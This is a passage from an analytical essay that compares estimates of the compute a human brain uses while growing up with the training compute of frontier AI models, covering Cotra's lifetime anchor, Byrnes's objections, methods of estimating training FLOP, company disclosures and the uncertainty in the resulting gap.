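A larger worry is that even rare changes to synapses might require constant computation. A synapse might have to track recent activity every millisecond to strengthen once a day. Over 10^9 seconds, updating that record every millisecond for every synapse would take at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, as much as the largest training runs. Carlsmith regards learning as one of the biggest uncertainties in the method. He also says that ignorance about how the brain learns is not in itself a reason to expect learning to take a lot of compute, which seems fair. Learning seems most likely to multiply the total by one to three, but it is the only adjustment in this section that could change the total by orders of magnitude.

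### Cotra's lifetime anchor

The total of 10^24 FLOP became well known through Cotra's forecast, which estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She defined a transformative model as one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six biology-based hypotheses, the lifetime anchor, supposes that machine learning is about as efficient as a child's learning, apart from a correction for the crudeness of current methods. Before that correction, the requirement was only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

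The correction is an inefficiency factor with a median of 1,000, which moves the centre of the estimate from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra says she chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had two reasons for making it large. First, models that were not close to transformative already needed far more experience than a person gets. A person would need about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read the 300 billion tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, and AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Second, she expected a transformative model to need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. A model ten times the size takes roughly a hundred times the training compute, because larger models need more data as well as more computation per second.

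Another reason came from Paul Christiano's comparisons of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought that training a model was more like manufacturing it than like running it. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like or an expectation that objects have edges. Researchers would have to build such knowledge into a model or use extra compute to train it to learn the same things.

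She spread the factor around 1,000, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher values. She then set the probability of every figure below 10^23 FLOP to zero, because AlphaStar had used about that much without being transformative. She also reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, by amounts that faded out as the figures rose. These changes removed about 30% of the distribution. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the forecast gives the resulting median as about 10^28 FLOP.

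Cotra gave this method a weight of 5% in her overall forecast. She gave a total of 65% to three estimates that combined the brain's FLOP/s with the data needs of artificial networks, and their medians ranged from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. She gave 10% to an estimate based on all of animal evolution.

She distrusted the lifetime anchor partly because it conflicted with what researchers knew about neural networks. By her formula for training data, a network with 10^15 parameters running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need around 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train, even if each second of experience counted as a separate example. 10^27 FLOP would be enough only if a model thousands of times smaller than the brain would work, or if researchers found a way within a few years to train models on far fewer examples. She thought both unlikely.

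She also argued from economics that if the lifetime anchor was right, there was a substantial chance that someone could already have trained a transformative model with less compute than AlphaStar, which had cost around $1 million, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Many companies could afford this, but none had trained such a model. World economic growth would also have had to jump from about 3% a year to about 30% with nothing in between. This is good evidence about the methods companies knew in 2020, but it can't count against a method nobody had found.

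### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes's 2021 argument started from the possibility of such a method. He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep neural networks and simple enough for people to understand, although nobody yet does, and that researchers will eventually find it. He did not fully believe these assumptions and offered no evidence for them, claiming only what would follow if they were true. Cotra had asked about 2020 algorithms, which largely excluded such breakthroughs, so the two were partly answering different questions.

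If the assumptions hold, neither of her reasons for distrust applies. The data needs of neural networks are not evidence about those of an algorithm that learns as people do, and companies could not have paid to run an algorithm they didn't know.

Byrnes also thought that the factor of 1,000 charged twice for the same inefficiency. Carlsmith's 10^15 is already a figure for a digital computer, so it includes any advantage that cells have over chips. Electricity gives a clearer case. An H100 chip draws 700 watts to match that figure at its peak. It would be a mistake to multiply the 700 watts by another 1,000 because machines generally use more energy than living things, since 700 watts is already what the machine uses. (Byrnes assumed much less efficient chips and got 200 kilowatts, but the reasoning is the same.)

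This is a strong objection to the comparison with manufacturing, but it doesn't answer Cotra's other reasons. A model that has to read for 100 lifetimes uses extra compute because of how it learns, and an estimate of the brain's operations per second can't already include that extra compute. Byrnes can dismiss the extra reading only by assuming, as he does, that the new algorithm would learn from about as much data as a person does.

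Byrnes went further and guessed that the factor should be well below 1 once engineers had spent a few years improving the code. Simulating every neuron gives a factor of exactly 1, but a programmer who understood the algorithm could write it directly. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate each transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes gives the example of a central pattern generator, a circuit in the nervous system that produces a steady rhythm. He imagines one in which 30 neurons pass a wave of activity around a loop, which could be replaced by one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

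The example suits Byrnes's argument because the circuit does a simple job and doesn't need to store anything. Much of the cortex stores what a person has learned, and a program that replaced it would still have to store and use that knowledge. Such a program could also need much less compute than the cortex, especially if the brain uses many noisy neurons to represent one quantity, but nobody can write it yet. A factor below 1 is therefore plausible on Byrnes's assumptions, but much harder to defend as a description of today's neural networks.

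If Byrnes is right, compute stopped being the obstacle some time ago, since training GPT-3.5 had already used more than 10^24 FLOP in 2022. He thought it plausible (a probability above about 25%) that training a brain-like system all the way to transformative AI would cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm.

### How the forecast has aged

Cotra's full forecast put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that the original date was about 20 years too late but that most of the framework held up. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting better algorithms to make each FLOP about 30% more useful every year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly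 on a study of image classifiers. When John Crox put newer measurements into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

According to Alexander, the strange anchors hardly affected the result because the highest and lowest cancelled out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is much harsher. It argues that estimating the compute needed was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A rough five-step calculation can tolerate an error of a factor of two in each step, since the errors usually come to less than a factor of five altogether, but it can't tolerate a step that has no connection with reality. Averaging several such estimates only hides the problem. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, treats the 30-year median as an example of badly reasoned timelines that controlled funding, though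 he asked readers to check his account before he wrote it up.

These arguments are mostly about the date, but the error over algorithms also matters for the inefficiency factor. Cotra's factor of 1,000 was for the methods of 2020. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that the compute required would halve every three and a half years, which would have reduced it by a factor of only about three by 2026. If algorithms instead improved threefold every year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 700. Her adjusted median of 10^28 FLOP would then be roughly 1.4 × 10^25, and an ordinary frontier run now uses several times that. Yet the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low for the kind of AI she had in mind, as she suspected. The evidence isn't decisive, because a new technology takes time to spread through an economy, and the threefold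 rate comes from tasks that models can already do.

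## How much compute frontier models used, 2023 to 2026

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, charts the leading models of recent years and finds no company-reported total for the training compute of any of them. For almost every leading model of the past year, her chart lacks even a rough outside estimate. The training compute figures in this comparison are therefore mostly estimates, as are the figures for human learning. Companies that train frontier models have to know how much compute they use, because they report it to regulators, and they could publish the totals at once.

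Most of the training compute figures in this section come from Epoch AI, which estimates a model's compute either from the hardware used to train it or from the size of the model and its training data.

### Counting chips and days

The hardware method works as in the V100 example above, with the number of chips as an extra factor. For GPT-4, the inputs come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from 2025, cites data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s at its peak. With 95 days, or 8.2 × 10^6 seconds, and a third of peak speed, the total is:

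25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 1/3 × 8.2 × 10^6 s ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI also estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is hardly an independent check, because its estimate is also based on the hardware and the length of the training run.

The fraction of peak speed that the chips reached is a guess. Chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, and a long run also loses time to breakdowns. Training GPT-4 would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 25% of peak and 2.6 × 10^25 at 40%. That range is small for estimates in this field, but both figures assume that the leaked details about the chips and the dates are correct.

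A training budget can replace the chip count in a compute estimate, because chip time has a market price. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Simon Willison posted the correction on his blog (Willison 2025). If the cost was $30 million and an H100 rented for $2 an hour, that would buy 15 million chip-hours, or 5.4 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At a third of the H100's peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch started from the same remarks and estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The range is wide because "a few tens of millions" is vague and outsiders don't know what Anthropic paid for an hour of chip time.

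### Multiplying parameters by tokens

If a company reveals the size of a model and the amount of text it processed in training, nobody needs to know anything about the chips. The two FLOP per parameter that each token costs to run, plus the four for learning from it, give:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The number in its name is its size in billions of parameters:

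6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch labels this estimate "high-precision", its best rating, and its GPT-4 estimate "low-precision". The formula is still an approximation because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. That computation grows as the texts get longer. The formula counts every token the model processes, so a document processed twice counts twice.

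Reinforcement learning compute has to be calculated separately. Generating an attempt at a task takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on the attempt takes about six more. Calculating the total requires the length of every attempt, including discarded ones, and companies rarely publish these lengths.

The formula also needs a correction for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. In a "mixture of experts" model, most layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, partly because it chooses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens,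 which gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a training compute estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. That error would make a modest training run appear to have used almost three times as much compute as GPT-4.

### Working back from test scores

Outsiders don't know the hardware or size of many models. For these models, Epoch infers the compute from scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across the benchmarks.

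Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, by hiding those figures and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 instead of 1.0 × 10^24.

You would expect errors like the one for DeepSeek-V2 when a developer has found a more efficient way to train, because the model scores well for its compute and the curve then overestimates how much compute it used. Epoch reduces the problem by comparing only with models that are at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but a reference group from 2024 becomes less suitable every year. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra compute they use on each answer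 also raises their scores. Its mid-2025 list therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Epoch believes all of them used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Some estimates also depend on other estimates. The start-up Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's figure for GPT-4. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch assumed that the better model had used at least as much, so it entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for both.

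### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

These are Epoch's figures for some of the largest models up to the middle of 2025:

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Status | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated from hardware and time | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Estimated from published size and data | High-precision |
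| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimated from hardware, time and company statements | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Estimated | No range given |

The errors can exceed the factor of ten mentioned earlier, and Ritchie puts the worst case at a factor of 30. Epoch estimated the figure for Claude Opus 4 without any information about how Anthropic trained it. It reasoned that the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used about as much compute as GPT-4, and that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It took Opus 4 to be larger still, and perhaps comparable to other companies' new models. The central figure for Opus 4 is close to the top of Epoch's range.

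Even the "high-precision" label on Grok 3's compute estimate depends partly on public statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. According to an article in Transformer, some people suggested in 2025 that xAI had completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a claim the article calls dubious, while others put its largest run closer to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's two Grok estimates fall between these figures.

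Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch placed above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, or 10 if investment levelled off and 80 if it boomed. Nobody outside the companies can properly check that projection now, because many of the models that might count have no compute estimate.

Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the largest figure in the table rose 24-fold in 28 months, or nearly fourfold a year. If fivefold growth had continued from GPT-4 until December 2026, the largest runs would now take about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, and even fourfold growth would give about 4 × 10^27. The highest estimates for models released in 2026 are around 10^27, so growth has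 probably slowed.

GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, by Epoch's estimate. Each earlier main GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. An article in Transformer gives a shortage of chips as one reason GPT-5 fell short of this. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. OpenAI needed many of those to answer users' questions and try out new methods. At a third of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would have taken almost six months to finish the run.

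Reinforcement learning also offered similar improvements for a small fraction of the compute, at least for a while. By late 2025 it had grown so quickly that its compute use was becoming comparable to pretraining's, and You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

### Guesses about Mythos and a statement from Anthropic

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. In June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. Outside analysts guessed that pretraining a model of this class had taken about 10^27 FLOP. They assumed that by late 2025 a leading company could devote 300 megawatts of computing to one run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s, each of which can perform 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At 40% of peak for three months, the calculation is:

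200,000 × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

This estimate also uses the hardware method, but with an assumed budget in place of the leaked information used for GPT-4. The result is how much compute Anthropic could have used for training, but a company with that much hardware might choose to train a smaller model and use the remaining chips for experiments.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave the first real evidence about its compute totals. Kaplan published the article on measuring capabilities mentioned earlier, and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, posted about the same subject on X. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes both in detail. McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute that goes into Anthropic's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced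 the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement to Kaplan's article.

Anthropic did not name the models, and "most" allows for exceptions. The statement covers only models released in 2026. This excludes Claude Opus 4, which is from 2025, and three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that appear on Kaplan's charts, including the strongest one Anthropic now uses.

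Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable could both have used more than 10^26 and the statement, as worded, would still be true. He thought Opus 5.5 probably had too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, might have used less. On this reading, the analysts could have been wrong about the typical Claude model but roughly right about the largest ones.

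The total apparently includes reinforcement learning. backslashN cites a post by McCandlish as confirming this, but 凤凰网 lists reinforcement learning, along with experiments and synthetic data, as work that still needs a great deal of compute. The two accounts are compatible if the final run includes some reinforcement learning and the company does much more of it in experiments.

It is less clear what counts as one run. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue training a finished pretrained model on more text, so that several releases share the same original run. If so, the total for a later release should include the compute of that original run. 凤凰网 describes Anthropic's figure as the compute for a single training run, which could mean either a model's whole training history or only its latest stage. Including the earlier stages could put a model that is just under the threshold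 over it.

### Why the number format matters

Nesov lowered his own guesses in response to the statement, partly because of the format in which chips store numbers. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses 8. An H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16.

A multiplication counts as one FLOP in both BF16 and FP8, so the format does not affect an estimate based on parameters and tokens. An estimate based on hardware depends on chip speed, which differs by format. Assuming FP8 when the company used BF16 makes the estimate twice as high as it should be on an H100 and 4.4 times as high on Rubin. A training run of 10^26 FLOP also needs twice as many H100s in BF16 as in FP8 to finish in the same time.

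Nesov's guesses for the Opus 4 series changed like this:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| H100s for the run | About 50,000 | About 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training FLOP | 3 × 10^26 | About 7 × 10^25 |

Half as many chips, each working at half the speed, do a quarter of the arithmetic. The formula gives the same result. At 60 tokens per active parameter, a model with 450 billion active parameters would train on 2.7 × 10^13 tokens, and 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is also within Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, though well below its central figure.

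He also now assumes that the chips reach only about 40% of their capacity when they serve users, instead of the 60% to 70% he assumed before. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so under the old assumption Anthropic would be making more profit at its current prices than he thinks it does.

All of these numbers are plausible, but Nesov adjusted several at once to fit a single new fact, and other combinations would have fitted it too. His new guesses are better mainly because they are consistent with Anthropic's limit. His working estimate for Fable 5 is now 3 × 10^26 in BF16, less than a quarter of the earlier 1.3 × 10^27. For Anthropic's next model, whose pretraining has been postponed to January 2027, he has lowered his estimate from 6 × 10^27 in FP8 to about 1.5 × 10^27 in BF16.

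### Whether a frontier model needs more than 10^26

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it doesn't limit the pace of its research. His reason is that better algorithms now account for most of the improvement in models. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments use so much of it.

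His charts offer some support. They compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and by their score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and that the benchmark scores come from different test settings, but neither problem affects a comparison among the three Sonnets.

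So models can improve a great deal without better pretraining. That is only indirect evidence about total compute, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the charts don't show how much each model received.

The recent Claude models fit Kaplan's claim less well. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for the Sonnets to 0.250 for Mythos Preview and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Nesov considers these models the most likely exceptions to the claim. If he is right, the best Claude models of 2026 needed more than 10^26 FLOP.

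Nesov estimates that training methods which became available during 2026 let a developer get the same results with about a third of the compute. He puts Fable 5 at 3 × 10^26, so a developer using these methods could match it with 10^26. But the frontier has moved by then, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Kaplan's prediction requires methods to keep improving quickly enough that a developer limited to 10^26 can keep up with rivals who have the same methods and ten times the compute. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so rivals may not have the same ones, and Kaplan's claim seems strongest in that case. But if Nesov is even roughly right about the run planned for January, Anthropic itself expects to gain something from going well past 10^26.

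Anthropic also has a reason to publicise the point, as it has been asking lawmakers to lower the compute threshold at which their rules apply. This is a reason for caution about the company's forecast. It doesn't make the statement about past models less credible, because Anthropic has the logs and a false total would be a serious matter with regulators.

### What the other companies have disclosed

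OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train its models, but in November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a curve showing the loss of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs, better data or better algorithms could explain the faster decline, but the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

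The figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP given earlier for GPT-6 Astra therefore remains an outside estimate. It is consistent with the OpenAI president's remark that training used more than 100,000 graphics chips. If these were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each could perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16. At 40% of peak, 100,000 of them would reach 10^27 FLOP in a little under four months, or in half that time in FP8. This calculation doesn't show that the run lasted that long.

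Google has published no training compute total for its leading Gemini models, and SpaceX's AI division, which was still xAI when it trained Grok 4, has published none for its own. In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs had probably taken place that Epoch lacked the information to estimate, since another estimate puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP.

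Ritchie argues that the companies could end the guessing about training compute within a day by publishing their totals. Kevin Lacker, one of her readers, replied that they would probably count FLOP in different ways, and the trouble with FP8 and BF16 suggests he is right. A total would be much more useful if the company also gave the number format and said whether it had included reinforcement learning and any earlier training run the model was built on.

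## How large the gap is and how far it depends on the brain estimate

Because not every company publishes its totals, outside estimates of training compute are off by perhaps a factor of three for a typical model and 30 in the worst case. The plausible range for the brain is much wider, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000. The table below gives the compute gap, which is training compute divided by lifetime learning compute, for six brain estimates and three sizes of training run. A gap above 1 means the model used more compute than the person. Each row uses 10^9 seconds for the time spent growing up, and the three runs are roughly those of GPT-4, a large model of 2026 and Grok 4.

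| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Gap for a run of 2 × 10^25 | Gap for a run of 10^26 | Gap for a run of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

At the usual estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, training GPT-4 took as much compute as 20 people use while growing up, and training Grok 4 took as much as 500 people use. At 10^13, a training run of 10^26 FLOP equals the compute 10,000 people use while growing up. At 10^17, the same run equals the compute of one person, and GPT-4 took a fifth of that amount. At 10^21, one person uses as much compute while growing up as 10,000 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

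Grok 4 was released more than two years after GPT-4 and used about 25 times as much training compute. Raising the brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^16.4 FLOP/s increases human lifetime compute by the same factor, so Grok 4's ratio to human lifetime compute at the higher estimate is about the same as GPT-4's at the lower one.

The bottom row is hard to defend, but it is included because people quote figures like Dettmers's. Carlsmith calculates that the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy, each second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would cap the brain estimate at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Even at that cap, a lifetime would take 40 times as much compute as training Grok 4.

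### The break-even brain estimate

It is possible to compare a person with a model without choosing a brain estimate at all, by asking how high the estimate would have to be for the two to come out level. This break-even brain estimate is the training compute divided by the seconds of growing up:

2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^9 s = 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^9 s = 10^17 FLOP/s

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^9 s = 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

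If the brain needs less than the break-even figure, the model used more compute than a person. GPT-4's break-even figure, 2 × 10^16, is within Carlsmith's plausible range, so in 2023 people who accepted that range could still disagree about whether AI had passed the human total. Grok 4's figure is above the whole range. Grok 3 was the first model with a break-even figure above 10^17, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 such models by the start of 2030 if current trends continue.

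Counting 20 years instead of 32 raises the break-even figure for a 10^26 run only from 10^17 to 1.6 × 10^17.

If a computer must update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds to match the brain, it would need 10^18 to 10^19 operations a second. A person would then use 2 to 20 times as much compute as training Grok 4 did. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, would be about level with the low end of that range.

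### Which input matters most

Three numbers go into the gap, and each has its own margin of error. In orders of magnitude, the multiplication and division become addition and subtraction:

log(gap) = log(training compute) − log(brain estimate) − log(seconds)

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.2 orders of magnitude for the brain estimate, 0.5 for training compute and 0.1 for the length of development. On a bell curve, each true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within one standard deviation of the central estimate. That range is a factor of 16 either way for the brain, a factor of 3 either way for training compute, and 25 to 40 years for development.

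These spreads are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The 1.2 figure comes from centering the estimate on 10^15 and assuming a 90% chance that Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 contains the right answer.

The errors have nothing to do with one another, since the number of chips xAI used doesn't depend on how synapses work. Their squares therefore add:

√(1.2² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = √1.70 ≈ 1.3

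The brain estimate accounts for 1.44 of the total variance of 1.70, or about 85%. Training compute accounts for about 15%, and the length of childhood for less than 1%.

If the central estimate of the gap is 100 times, with a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, there is a roughly 88% chance that the true gap is between 1 and 10,000 times. The chance that it is within a factor of ten of the central estimate, between 10 and 1,000 times, is only 56%.

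If the companies disclosed their exact training compute, the 56% would rise only to 59%. It would rise to 95% if neuroscientists showed that the right brain estimate was exactly 10^15.

The results depend a lot on the spread assumed for the brain, as this table shows. The other two spreads stay the same throughout.

| Standard deviation of the brain estimate | Its share of the variance | Gap above 1 | Gap from 1 to 10,000 | Gap from 10 to 1,000 |
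|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71% | 98% | 96% | 71% |
| 1.2 | 85% | 94% | 88% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 30% |

The spread for training compute matters less than the spread for the brain estimate, but it still matters for a model whose developer has disclosed nothing. Doubling the training compute spread to a full order of magnitude lowers the brain estimate's share of the variance to 59% and the chance that the gap is between 10 and 1,000 times to 48%.

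Keeping the original spreads but moving the central brain estimate to 10^14 gives a 99% chance that the model used more compute than the person. Moving it to 10^16 gives a 78% chance. In both cases, the chance that the gap is a factor of 10 to 1,000 is 44%.

### What Carlsmith's probabilities imply

A spread of 1.2 is probably too narrow. In his appendix, Carlsmith gives rough probabilities for the FLOP/s needed to run one kind of brain model, and they translate directly into gaps for a run of 10^26 FLOP:

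| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Carlsmith's probability | Gap for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Above 10,000 |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 100 to 10,000 |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 1 to 100 |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | Below 0.0001 |

On these numbers, there is a 75% chance that the model used more compute than the person, and a 60% chance that it used between 1 and 10,000 times as much. A bell curve needs a standard deviation of two to three orders of magnitude to roughly match these probabilities, so the bottom two rows of the previous table are closer to what Carlsmith believed than the row for 1.2. These results still treat the training run's compute and the length of childhood as exact.

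A larger training run only slightly raises the chance of exceeding a person's lifetime compute. If the 20% probability for brain estimates from 10^17 to 10^21 is spread evenly over those four orders of magnitude, the chance that Grok 4 used more compute than a person is about 78%, three points higher than for a run a fifth of the size. Most of the remaining doubt comes from brain estimates so high that no existing run would match the lifetime compute they imply.

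It is less clear how seriously to take that doubt. Carlsmith saw little positive evidence that a brain model needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s. He gave a 20% probability to the range between 10^17 and 10^21, partly because the range is so wide, some experts would put their own estimates there, and he wanted to allow for unforeseen mistakes. He also warned that his probabilities were still shifting in the last stages of the project. This is a reasonable way to set probabilities about unsettled science, but it means that the upper tail mostly reflects a general lack of knowledge.

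The probabilities also apply only to models with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. A program that worked differently might need fewer FLOP/s, which would make the gap larger than the table shows.

Carlsmith reports, but did not investigate, Christiano's view that the brain does at least some tasks nearly optimally while using a large part of its resources. If that is right, no program could match everything a brain does with a tiny fraction of the compute, and the gap can't be vastly larger than the estimates from neurons and synapses imply.

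### Published versions of the calculation

Most people who use the figure of 10^24 FLOP, or the rate behind it, took the rate from Carlsmith, so the figure is less well established than its frequent use can make it look.

Cotra's 2020 comparison with AlphaStar amounts to a compute gap of 0.1, meaning the person used ten times as much compute as the training run. With the same brain estimate, the gap for Grok 4 is 500, and the whole increase comes from larger training runs. Her figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for running a transformative model, which she set ten times above the brain estimate, is easy to confuse with it. Using that figure in place of the brain estimate would reduce the gap for a 10^26 FLOP run from 100 to 10.

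*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a similar upward adjustment. It starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. The result, for the tasks that are hardest to automate, is 10^24 FLOP a year, which happens to be the number usually quoted for a whole human lifetime. This rate is equivalent to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Over 32 years it would add up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^26 FLOP training run would be only about 3 times larger.

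That shift may be sensible in the economic model, which has to predict what AI systems will cost to run. In an estimate of the human total, it would be the double-counting of inefficiency that Byrnes complained about. *GATE*'s uncertainty range is more useful here. It extends two orders of magnitude on either side of the central figure, so the gap for a 10^26 run could be anything from about 0.03 to 300.

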